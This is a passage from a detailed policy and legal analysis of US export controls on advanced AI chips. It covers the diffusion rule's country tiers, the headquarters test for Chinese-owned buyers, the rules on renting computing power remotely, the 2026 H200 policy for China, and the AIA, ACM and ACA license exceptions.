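The simplest explanation for Taiwan's inclusion is that its factories make most of the advanced processors that the rule controlled. It was included despite an imperfect record on diversion. At the event with Estevez, Allen said he had heard that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made a large majority of all Ascend 910B chips, which are AI processors from the Chinese company Huawei. Estevez replied that TSMC had worked with BIS to stop this. Making chips for Huawei was a different problem from the resale of Nvidia chips, but it still involved advanced technology reaching a Chinese company that US controls were meant to exclude.

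Allen pointed to smuggling to explain why Singapore and Israel were left out of Tier 1. He called Singapore a massive source of smuggling to China and said Israel had a history of smuggling through its territory. He also named Turkey as a route to Russia. Harithas described a broader, unofficial "secondary filter", under which even a dependable ally could fail if its export controls did not match American ones or it lacked the capacity to enforce them. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, similarly read the tiers as a judgment of each country's willingness to prevent diversion to China.

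Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, proposed adding Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU to the favored group because these countries presented low smuggling and governance risks. They did not propose adding Singapore. Their view of Israel contradicts Allen's. Neither side gave figures on seizures or prosecutions, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter.

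### Explanations for the excluded Europeans

The risk of smuggling explains the European exclusions less well. Harithas wrote that Eastern European countries had been flagged as diversion risks, but he named no cases. Under the 2023 rule, BIS had also let companies in most of these countries buy advanced chips without a license.

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) offered a political explanation: the eighteen had explicitly aligned themselves with Washington's policies toward China. The inclusion of Japan and the Netherlands supports this, because both had restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China. So does the exclusion of Hungary, where Chinese companies have invested heavily. But BIS's exclusion of Lithuania is strong evidence against it, because Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name in 2021 and faced Chinese trade retaliation as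 a result. The inclusion of Spain also counts against it, because Spain's government was seeking Chinese investment in 2024.

Harithas suggested that Switzerland's neutrality and India's tradition of nonalignment counted against them. Austria and Ireland are also neutral, but only Ireland was included in Tier 1. The trade publication DigiTimes cited sources who wondered whether some countries were excluded because their leaders sympathized with Russia. That could apply to Hungary and Slovakia, but hardly to Poland or the Baltic states, which are among Ukraine's firmest supporters.

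Portugal's exclusion is the hardest to explain, because the country was a founding member of NATO, belongs to all four export control regimes, and is neither neutral nor friendly to Russia. BIS may have set out to write a short list and had to draw a line somewhere among quite similar countries. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) cited Portugal, Switzerland and Poland as proof that appearances drove the whole list, but a government mainly concerned with appearances would probably have included Poland, whose exclusion caused one of the loudest protests.

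### Dividing the EU single market

Goods move between EU members without customs checks. Under the diffusion rule, a company in Berlin could have bought 10,000 H100s without a license but would have needed BIS's permission to send them to a customer in Warsaw. The limit on renting computing power to outsiders would also have applied to Polish companies, so a Polish developer could not have avoided Poland's cap by using German data centers for its largest training runs.

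European governments objected within days. The Baltic foreign ministers warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" in their *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, reproduced by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Members of the European Parliament made the same complaint in a formal question to the European Commission. The two responsible commissioners said in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk".

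There is a reasonable case for judging EU members separately, but the EU's open internal borders weaken it. Each member issues its own export licenses and runs its own customs service, so enforcement of the EU's common list of controlled goods can be strict in one country and lax in another. But a smuggler with a front company in Germany could have driven servers to Hungary without passing a customs post. Keeping Hungary off the Tier 1 list would have stopped large direct orders from Hungarian companies but done little about chips already in another member state.

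### NATO allies outside Tier 1

Excluding NATO members caused as much anger as dividing the EU. Estonia's government called it "thoughtless and harmful", according to AFP's *Estonia slams 'harmful' US curbs on AI chip exports* (2025). According to Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025), Poland's digital ministry complained that Washington had not consulted it at any stage, and President Andrzej Duda said the United States had placed Poland among countries it did not consider its most trusted friends.

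The same article argues that the United States had already shown its trust by selling Poland F-35 fighters, which contain some of its most sensitive military technology. The sale is good evidence of political trust and of Poland's ability to guard military secrets, but weaker evidence that Poland could stop AI chips from being diverted. An air force keeps its jets on guarded bases, whereas private companies buy AI chips and can resell them, so preventing diversion requires customs officers and export investigators.

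The rule's defenders mainly replied that Tier 2 status was less of a burden than it sounded. Estevez said buyers almost anywhere could still get large numbers of chips through licenses, validated data centers, government-to-government agreements or US cloud companies. Winter-Levy noted that the rule would mostly affect the few countries with the ambition and ability to build major AI data centers. According to Defense One (2025), a senior White House official told reporters that many Tier 2 countries had waited a long time for licenses and would no longer need them for small orders.

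The official's point was true of the Gulf states and Central Asia but not of Poland, which had needed no license for orders of any size. Harithas also disputed the idea that a cap hardly matters to countries with small AI industries. He argued that being unlikely to win is very different from being forbidden to try, and that forbidding countries to try will breed resentment. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, took the rule as a message to countries like his to forget about developing the most advanced AI themselves.

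### No published route upward

The rule set no conditions that a country could meet to join Tier 1. Governments could raise their caps by giving Washington certain assurances, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy observed that the rule did not mention moving from Tier 2 to Tier 1. They thought this omission weakened American leverage and made the policy look designed to exclude the Global South permanently.

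BIS had promoted Bulgaria, Estonia and Lithuania under its older computer controls, but the diffusion rule placed all three in Tier 2. Bulgaria had earned its promotion through its NATO membership and export controls, and BIS did not explain why these were no longer enough.

Critics disagreed about how precise the conditions for promotion should be. *Trump Should Support European AI Allies*, a commentary from the transatlantic relations think tank CEPA, asked Washington to state any security concerns publicly and agree on standards that Poland and the Baltic states would have to meet. Harithas also wanted clear requirements, and he proposed an intermediate "Tier 2A" with higher caps for countries that strengthened enforcement. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted the United States to say only that promotion was possible, so that it could keep its bargaining power. Their approach might have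 won more concessions from a government eager for chips, but it would have given Poland little guidance about what to fix.

Officials answered that the rule was a starting point. Sullivan said on the January call that its application would have to change as circumstances did, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she fully expected the next administration to make changes after the 120-day comment period. BIS could have added a country at any time by amending the supplement, but it had added none by May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

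## Tier 3 and the test of where a company is headquartered

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed states of Country Group D:5. BIS treated companies headquartered in those places the same way, even when they bought chips for a site elsewhere. Much of the restriction's effect came from this headquarters test, because a Chinese company with a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia can use chips without bringing them into China.

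### The arms-embargo list

In January 2025, Country Group D:5 had 23 members:

- **Asia:** Afghanistan, Burma, Cambodia, China and North Korea
- **Middle East:** Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Syria
- **Africa:** the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe
- **Europe:** Belarus and Russia
- **Americas:** Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela

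BIS takes this group of countries from the State Department's list of those to which the United States generally refuses to sell arms, rather than selecting them for their interest in AI. If the two differ, the State Department's list prevails.

The embargoes have different causes. The United States stopped arms sales to China after the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. Haiti is under a UN arms embargo aimed at its gangs. The State Department embargoed Cambodia in December 2021, citing Chinese military influence there, corruption and human rights abuses. It embargoed Nicaragua in March 2024, citing repression and security ties with Russia.

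BIS began using the whole group for its chip controls in October 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS also extended its controls on chipmaking equipment that month, from covering China and Macau to covering 21 other embargoed countries as well. Nicaragua became the twenty-second of these other countries in March 2024 because of a decision about weapons.

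The chip policy made little difference for some Tier 3 countries. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria were already under much broader trade embargoes, and since 2022 exporters had needed a license to send Russia or Belarus anything on the Commerce Control List. But a university in Cambodia that wanted a single H100 server faced the same presumption of denial as a large Chinese AI company. BIS has since used a narrower list in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, which requires exporters to name remote users from eight places: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

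Macau needed a separate mention because the EAR list it apart from mainland China, so China's place in D:5 does not cover it. Hong Kong, by contrast, has counted as part of China since December 2020. BIS extended its AI chip controls to Macau in January 2023, three months after imposing them on China, because Macau is a Chinese territory and buyers there could easily have sent chips to the mainland.

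### A presumption of denial

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its presumption of denial for Tier 3 in the diffusion rule. This is weaker than a ban because BIS can still make exceptions, but few companies will plan a data center around getting one.

Unlike in Tier 2, the quantity of chips did not matter. Tier 3 had no national allocation, and its companies could not use the exception for small orders or apply to become validated end users.

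### The headquarters test

A buyer counted as Tier 3 if it or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership, so inserting a holding company in a third country made no difference. The place of registration did not matter either. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, are both registered in the Cayman Islands but have their headquarters in Hangzhou and Shenzhen.

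The October 2022 controls had no headquarters test. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could legally buy A100s without a license and run them there for its parent. BIS began requiring a license for such purchases in its October 2023 rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the requirement to § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, a control on particular buyers that applied in every country.

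The 2023 version relied heavily on sellers to check who owned the buyer. An exporter shipping to Malaysia needed a license only if the buyer had a Tier 3 parent. If the exporter missed the parent or chose not to look, it would not apply for a license, and BIS would not learn of the sale. The diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement would have added a second check, because large orders from Malaysian companies would have needed BIS's approval regardless of who owned the companies.

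### Four companies

The table shows how the test applies to four large orders of H100s under three sets of rules, assuming no separate restriction on the buyer or the use.

| Buyer and location | From November 2023 | Under the diffusion rule | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cloud firm's data center in Malaysia | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial | License |
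| Singapore company with a Chinese parent, in Singapore | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial | License |
| Indian company's data center in Germany | No license | License, presumption of approval | No license |
| US company's data center in Brazil | No license | License, presumption of approval, or universal validation | No license if the exporter files reports |

The first two buyers get the same result for slightly different reasons. The cloud firm is headquartered in China. The Singapore company may have its headquarters, management and customers in Singapore, but its result depends on where its parent is headquartered.

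An Indian company ordering chips for a data center in Frankfurt could not use the exception for Tier 1 buyers, which required a buyer to be both located and headquartered in Tier 1. It had to apply and wait, unlike a German competitor, but it had a good chance of getting its chips because the Bureau of Industry and Security gave a presumption of approval to any buyer "headquartered or located" in a Tier 1 country. The same order for a site in Mumbai would have counted toward India's cap.

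The US company in Brazil was the reverse case, headquartered in a Tier 1 country but operating in a Tier 2 country. Its license applications also received a presumption of approval. A company building in several Tier 2 countries would probably have preferred a Universal VEU, so that it didn't have to apply for a license for each order.

The Tier 3 policy prevails when a data center seems to qualify for both presumptions, such as one in Germany (Tier 1) that belongs to a company headquartered in China (Tier 3). The Bureau of Industry and Security stated this when it revised the paragraph in January 2026.

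### Confusion over the test after May 2025

The diffusion rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips from § 744.23 into § 742.6, the section with the new worldwide license requirement. When the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the headquarters requirement had been suspended too, since it now existed only as part of the worldwide requirement.

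BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, with guidance that the headquarters requirement had applied continuously since November 2023 and that the non-enforcement policy covered only the newer destination-based requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* points out that BIS also referred companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which may mean it expected to find some. According to Quartz (2026), the underlying question was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get high-end chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

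Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that Beijing criticized the guidance, but lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction. Until further notice, BIS let genuine data center operators keep using and servicing chips they already had, so a company that had misread the policy did not have to switch off its servers.

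### What the test did not reach

An ordinary buyer's status under the diffusion rule depended on where it and its ultimate parent were headquartered, and a minority investor is not normally a parent. A Singapore company in which a Chinese fund owned 30 percent would therefore pass if nobody in Tier 3 controlled it. A company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore would also pass, provided it had really moved its headquarters and had no parent left in China. Data centers applying for validation faced closer scrutiny of such ties.

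Renting chips was the larger gap, because BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, a position it had reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Malaysian company with Malaysian owners could therefore buy thousands of chips and rent them all to one customer in Beijing. The diffusion rule did not directly forbid this, but it would have limited how many chips the company could buy and let BIS attach conditions. Once the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule, a Malaysian company could again buy chips without applying to BIS.

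TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that firms such as Singapore-based Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, says more cautiously that Megaspeed is suspected of selling such access.

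BIS's November 2026 rule extends the headquarters test from the buyer to the buyer's customers. The license requirement, which starts above 12 million TPP, depends on what the exporter knows about the data center's customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for local customers may need a license before renting them to a Chinese customer. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

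The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on shopping sites and social media. It also told exporters and data centers to investigate any direct or indirect Tier 3 ownership of their customers. That should reveal more minority stakes, though the license requirement still depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

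BIS still treats renting chips more leniently than buying them. It reviews applications under the new requirement case by case, whereas a Chinese company that wants to own chips in Malaysia has faced a presumption of denial. The difference may be small in practice for the largest Chinese AI developers, since the rule is meant to stop them from training advanced models on rented chips.

### The notified route for lesser chips

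Tier 3 buyers could get controlled chips without a license only through License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which BIS created in October 2023. The exporter describes a planned sale to BIS and waits up to 25 days to learn whether it may go ahead or must apply for a license. The exception covers sales to D:5 countries and Macau, and to companies headquartered there.

NAC is closed to data-center chips at or above the 3A090.a limits, such as the A100 and H100. It is open to two other kinds of chip:

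- Chips in 3A090.b, the weaker band. These have a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 and a performance density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92. Nvidia's A30, a data-center card with a TPP of about 2,640 and a density of about 3.2, is an example.
- Chips that reach the 3A090.a limits but that the manufacturer did not design or market for data centers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300.

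The diffusion rule kept NAC but required exporters to supply more information. They had to state the chip's memory bandwidth, list the approvals the buyer had received in the past twelve months, and say whether the chips would go into a data center or computing cluster. If so, they had to give the total TPP of the finished cluster and say who would use it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also published the questions its reviewers would ask. They would check for ties to military or intelligence organizations, whether a company from the United States or a partner country would use the chips internally, and whether a chip had a TPP above 2,800 or memory bandwidth above 1,000 gigabytes per second. The A30 is below both figures, with a bandwidth of 933 gigabytes per second. The RTX 4090 exceeds both, though its bandwidth is only 1,008.

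BIS expected these changes to make reviews faster and to let it approve more sales at the first attempt. They also addressed a weakness of controls based on single chips. Ten thousand A30s in one building could be a serious training cluster, and BIS would have learned about the building from the new form. As with most of the diffusion rule, the non-enforcement announcement came just before exporters had to comply.

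### The January 2026 policy on chips for China

Until 15 January 2026, an application to export an H200 to a data center in China faced a presumption of denial. BIS then switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above it.

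The easier review comes with a long list of conditions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an applicant must:

- show that the chip is already on sale in the United States and that exports will not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them;
- keep total exports of the product to China and Macau to no more than half of the computing power shipped to US customers in the same product;
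- confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no prohibited party will have remote access;
- describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens its customers;
- list any remote customers from the eight places named earlier; and
- have an independent laboratory in the United States test a sample from every shipment.

If the buyer rents out the chips, it must also agree not to pass models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS approves.

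The first two conditions protect American customers more than American security. They prevent Chinese buyers from being served before US buyers, but would allow very large exports of a popular chip. The security conditions are harder to verify, because a laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200 before export but cannot find out who uses it in Shenzhen a year later.

The policy is also oddly narrow. It covers exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, but not reexports from other countries or shipments to Chinese companies' sites abroad. A Chinese company can therefore get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai but faces a presumption of denial for the same chips in Malaysia, where US officials could probably inspect them more easily. BIS also did not extend the policy to the rest of Country Group D:5, so H200 exports to Haiti and Cambodia now face stricter review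 than exports to China, even though BIS designed the controls to restrain China.

Sales began slowly. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress of "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing caused part of the delay, because it requires its own import licenses and wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

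James put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. That allowance is hard to reconcile with the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, unless BIS has been willing to set the presumption aside. An allowance of 100,000 H200s, at 15,800 TPP each, comes to 1.58 billion TPP, twice what the diffusion rule's standard cap would have let BIS license to all of Poland or India through 2027.

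The two parts of the policy reflect conflicting aims within the US government. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on rented chips and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule to the end.

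## License exceptions for Tier 1 buyers, chip manufacturing and consumer cards

The diffusion rule's license requirement applied worldwide, so a German bank buying H100s, a Mexican factory assembling servers and a São Paulo shop importing gaming cards would all have needed BIS's permission. BIS did not want to review most such sales, so it allowed them under three license exceptions. It created Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) for buyers in Tier 1 and Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) for companies that make or store chips. It also extended Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), an existing exception for gaming cards and other chips not meant for data centers, from some countries to nearly all.

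### AIA: chips for Tier 1 companies

A company could receive controlled chips under AIA if it was located in a Tier 1 country and both it and its ultimate parent were headquartered in Tier 1 countries. These countries did not have to be the same, so a Japanese bank's data center in Ireland qualified. AIA set no limit on quantity, and a buyer could use the chips to train its own frontier model.

Most of the paperwork fell to the seller. Under § 740.27 of the EAR, it had to:

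1. tell the buyer which control-list entry each product belonged to;
2. obtain a signed certificate from the buyer, once only;
3. notify the buyer in writing with each shipment that the goods were coming under AIA; and
4. send the certificate to BIS if the buyer was receiving a cumulative total of 253 million TPP.

The buyer made three promises in the certificate, and BIS could waive any of them. The buyer would not supply the chips for any use or to any user that part 744 of the EAR prohibits, such as a weapons program or a company on a US restricted list. It would not transfer them to a company located or headquartered outside Tier 1. It also would not rent computing power to such companies for training models above the model-weight threshold.

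The second promise covered transfers within a company as well as resale, and the certificate had no expiry date. A French company would have needed permission to move servers to its own subsidiary in Warsaw, or to sell its old H100s to an Indian buyer years later.

The "ultimate consignee", which AIA defined as the owner of the chips, had to sign the certificate. If a leasing company owned the servers and a cloud provider ran them, the leasing company had to sign, even though the cloud provider chose the customers. The leasing company would have had to write the same limits into its contract with the provider.

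### Renting out Tier 1 computing power

The promise about renting was narrower than the one about resale. It applied only to training models covered by entry 4E091, which started at 10^26 operations, so a Polish company could still have rented chips in Frankfurt to run finished models or train smaller ones. BIS also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best openly published model, so better open models would have raised the threshold and loosened the limit on renting.

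The Bureau of Industry and Security worded this promise in two ways. In the rule's explanatory preamble, the buyer agreed not to give outsiders access "sufficient to train" a covered model. In the regulation itself, and so in the certificate, the buyer agreed not to provide access "for training" one. Suppose an Indian company wanted to rent 30,000 H100s from a Dutch cloud provider to answer customers' questions with a finished model. The regulation's wording would allow this, but the preamble's would not, because 30,000 H100s are enough to train a covered model in about 100 days.

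The regulation's version is the one that binds companies, but it is harder to enforce. A cloud provider always knows how many chips a customer is renting but may not know what the customer is computing.

The certificate did not apply to data centers in the United States, since installing chips there involves no export. For these data centers, BIS only added a warning to its list of "red flags", the signs of a possible violation that it expects exporters to investigate. A cloud provider helping a company from outside Tier 1 to train a covered model should ask whether the customer plans to take the model abroad. If so, the provider should apply for a license or tell the customer to apply. BIS warned that the provider could otherwise be aiding and abetting a violation.

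A Polish developer could therefore have trained its largest model in Virginia, but would have needed permission from BIS to train it in Frankfurt. If it then applied to export the weights from Virginia to Poland, the application would have faced a presumption of denial, though the developer could have kept the weights in Virginia and served Polish users over the internet.

### The report at 253 million TPP

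The reporting threshold of 253 million TPP equals about 16,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, a little under a third of a Tier 2 country's cap. Running at 40 percent of their peak, 16,000 H100s would take about six months to perform 10^26 operations. BIS did not say how it chose the number, but it is close to the amount of computing power a buyer would realistically need to train a covered model.

Section 740.27 was inconsistent about when sellers had to submit the certificate to BIS. Its first paragraph required submission without mentioning a minimum, while its last paragraph required it only at 253 million TPP. A law firm's summary on JD Supra follows the last paragraph. That reading must be right, since the threshold would otherwise have no purpose.

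The regulation was less clear about how sellers should add up the total. It gave no period for the count, whereas the exception for small orders used the calendar year. It also did not specify whether a seller had to include chips bought from its competitors. A buyer could have ordered 10,000 H100s from each of two suppliers without either supplier's sales reaching the threshold alone. The seller had to submit the certificate before its first shipment, but a buyer that placed many modest orders might not reach 253 million TPP until years later.

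The same paragraph relied on a notice described in "(b)(4)", but there is no (b)(4); the notice is in (b)(3). eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* still contained the mistake in August 2026.

AIA would have helped BIS only a little in monitoring the flow of chips around the world. When the rule came out, an official told reporters that its overall structure would help with this, according to Export Compliance Daily. Under AIA, BIS would have received certificates from the largest Tier 1 buyers, but those buyers did not have to report their inventories or accept inspections. US customs filings show which exception an exporter used, but only for goods leaving the United States, and many AI servers go straight from factories in Asia to customers elsewhere.

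### Tier 2 companies with sites in Tier 1

An Indian company's data center in Germany, a Tier 1 country, could not use AIA, so it needed a license for a large order. For other purchases, it could still use ACM, ACA and the exception for small orders, according to a table by the law firm Covington.

The regulation gave conflicting rules for how BIS would review the license application. One paragraph gave a presumption of approval to any shipment to a Tier 1 country, but the next applied the country caps to any company headquartered in Tier 2. Both paragraphs covered a shipment to an Indian company in Frankfurt. The preamble supports the presumption of approval, and Covington reads the rule the same way. The chips probably would not have counted toward India's cap either, because BIS planned to add up what it had licensed "to each destination", and the destination was Germany.

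AIA was broader for model weights than for chips. For example, a US company's data center in Warsaw that met certain security requirements could have received a covered model's weights under AIA, but not the chips to run them.

### ACM: from the foundry to the customer

An AI chip usually crosses several borders before anyone uses it. Without an exception, most of these shipments would have required a license, and licenses for factories in Malaysia or Mexico would have counted toward those countries' caps. A Malaysian plant assembling 1,000 servers a week, each with eight H100s, would have used up the country's cap in just over six weeks, even if every server was then exported.

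License exception ACM, in § 740.28, let private companies outside Tier 3 receive controlled chips for development, production or storage, provided that no Tier 3 company owned the recipient and the finished products were for customers outside Tier 3. The law firm Wiley Rein writes in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* that the exception built on an existing temporary general license, which BIS had issued to avoid disrupting supply chains.

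The table follows an Nvidia chip from Taiwan to a data center in Texas, assuming that only private companies handle it.

| Movement | Route | What allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry passes finished wafers to a packaging company | Within Taiwan | ACM |
| The packaging company sends chips to a server factory | Taiwan to Malaysia | ACM |
| The factory moves servers to a warehouse | Within Malaysia | ACM |
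| The warehouse sends servers to a plant that builds them into racks | Malaysia to Mexico | ACM |
| The plant delivers the racks to the data center | Mexico to the United States | No license needed |

The last delivery needs no license because the EAR regulate exports from the United States and movements abroad, and a shipment into the United States is neither. If the racks went to a German company in Munich instead, the seller could use AIA. If they went to a Brazilian company in São Paulo, the seller would need a license unless the order was small or the buyer was a validated end user. ACM did not cover deliveries to customers that would use the chips.

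AIA would have been a poor substitute for ACM even inside Taiwan. A packaging company using AIA would have had to promise not to send the chips outside Tier 1, but it needed to ship them to Malaysia, which was outside Tier 1, for the next step.

ACM also covered development, so Nvidia could have sent new chips for testing to its large engineering centers in Israel and India, which were both in Tier 2.

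### Which chips and companies qualified for ACM

A second BIS rule, on due diligence by foundries, narrowed license exceptions AIA and ACM on 16 January 2025. Bare chips above the 3A090.a limits now qualified only if an "approved" or "authorized" company had designed them. Approved designers were on a BIS list, which Covington describes as mainly Western multinationals. Authorized designers were other companies, from Taiwan and certain partner countries, that let the foundry report information about them to BIS. Authorized designers would lose this status unless they applied for approval by 13 April 2026.

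BIS made this change because a foundry relies on its customer to say what a chip can do. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that Chinese companies could get restricted chips made by giving a foundry the wrong classification. TSMC's production of chips for Huawei had already shown this risk. The paper concludes that the two rules together closed most such loopholes.

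ACM excluded any company that a non-US government, even an allied one, wholly owned or "otherwise controlled". The section did not define control, but a small stake, such as the Taiwanese government's holding of about 6 percent in TSMC, would presumably have been acceptable. BIS did not explain the exclusion. It may have worried that a government could order a company it owned to keep the chips.

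Companies could not use chips received under ACM to train AI models. This ban appears only in the preamble, but it follows from the regulation, which limits ACM to development, production and storage. The EAR definition of production includes testing, so a factory could probably have run a short training job to check that a server worked, but it could not have used unsold servers to train a model for itself.

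Companies had to count the controlled items entering and leaving each facility, and update the figures at least every six months, to show where the chips had gone. BIS's *License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* (2025), the section as amended that January, assigns this duty to the companies shipping the goods, while Covington assigns it to the company receiving them. Both would have needed the figures, since a supplier cannot know what has left someone else's factory without asking.

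Companies' records of chips received and shipped were the main safeguard against chips staying unnoticed in a Tier 2 country. If a Malaysian factory had received 50,000 chips and shipped 45,000, its records would have shown 5,000 still there. But companies did not have to send these records to BIS, so it would have noticed a problem only if it had asked to see them.

### Why ACM chips did not count toward the caps

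BIS planned to measure each country's progress toward its cap by adding up the TPP of the chips licensed for export there. Shipments under ACM needed no license, so they did not count toward the total. This suited the purpose of the caps, which was to limit the computing power installed in a country, because servers awaiting shipment do not add to that power as long as they eventually leave.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip companies, warned that the same chips would count repeatedly as they moved through the supply chain. In its example, chips with a real capacity of 0.9 million TPP pass through several countries and add 2.7 million TPP to those countries' combined totals.

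This is not true of shipments under ACM, and the association's example does not mention the exception. The warning is more persuasive for chips that ACM excluded, such as those from a designer BIS had not approved. The foundry would have needed a license to ship these, and the due diligence rule did not let it rely on the designer's specifications. The association pointed out that the foundry might then have been unable to calculate the TPP it had to report in its application.

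The association objected more strongly to how ACM treated repairs. The EAR class maintenance, repair and refurbishment as "use" rather than production, so ACM did not cover them. A data center in Texas could receive a new server from a Malaysian factory, but if the server failed, sending it back for repair might require a license. An older exception for servicing and replacement parts would have covered some of these cases. In the others, the association said, the repair would have counted toward the cap of the country doing the repair, even though the server was there only temporarily.

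The association also objected to the six-monthly reports on shipments between companies in the same group, noting that the exception for encryption products did not require them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because BIS was trying to keep track of physical stocks of chips, and servers can go missing from a subsidiary's warehouse as easily as from any other company's.

### ACA: gaming cards and other chips not meant for data centers

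Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,300, above the 4,800 limit in entry 3A090.a, which applies whatever the chip is for. From November 2023, exporters needed a license to send the card to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates unless they used an exception, which ACA provided. ACA did not have to cover Brazil, Poland or Germany because the AI chip rules did not require a license for those countries.

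The worldwide license requirement changed this, because it applied to everything in 3A090.a. If BIS had left ACA as it was, the RTX 4090 would have become harder to sell in Germany than in Vietnam. The other exceptions did not suit retail sales. Under AIA, a gamer in Berlin would have had to sign a certificate promising not to rent out the card for training frontier models. The exception for small orders also required a certificate, and it excluded sales through distributors.

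The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) solved the problem by replacing the list of countries in ACA with "any destination worldwide", apart from Tier 3 countries and companies headquartered there. A seller using ACA could sell any quantity without getting a certificate from the buyer or notifying BIS. Sales to Tier 3 still required advance notice under Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). But once a card was legally in China, a shop there could resell it within the country under ACA.

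ACA did not cover a chip above the 3A090.a limits if its maker had designed or marketed it for data centers. Nvidia's L40S, for example, could not be exported under ACA because it is a data-center card, even though it uses the same type of chip as the RTX 4090.

A Tier 2 company could have imported about 150,000 RTX 4090s under ACA without telling BIS, even though their combined TPP equals a Tier 2 country's entire cap. The cards would have made a poor training cluster, because each has only 24 gigabytes of memory and lacks the fast direct links between chips that large training runs need, but they would have been more useful for running small models.

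The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the rule imposed sweeping controls on consumer products as well as data-center ones. The rule's text did impose these controls, but ACA removed the license requirement for most consumer sales outside Tier 3. Sellers still had to classify each product and check who owned the buyer. The association asked BIS to simplify both ACA and NAC. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, also raised updates to these two exceptions, along with the implementation of AIA and ACM, in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

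### Unclear terms and BIS's response

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide, called the rule's controls and exceptions arguably the most complex BIS had ever issued. All three exceptions depended on where a company was "headquartered", a word the rule did not define. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked for a definition and a clear process for companies to confirm their status.

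This mattered for companies such as the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, which has its legal seat in Amsterdam and its head office near Geneva. If BIS went by the head office, the company counted as Swiss and could not use AIA, even for its sites in France and Italy.

BIS's January 2025 FAQ dealt mainly with deadlines, country caps and validated data centers. Officials had said that public comments might lead to changes, but two days before the comment period ended, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS never revised AIA or clarified how to count toward 253 million TPP.

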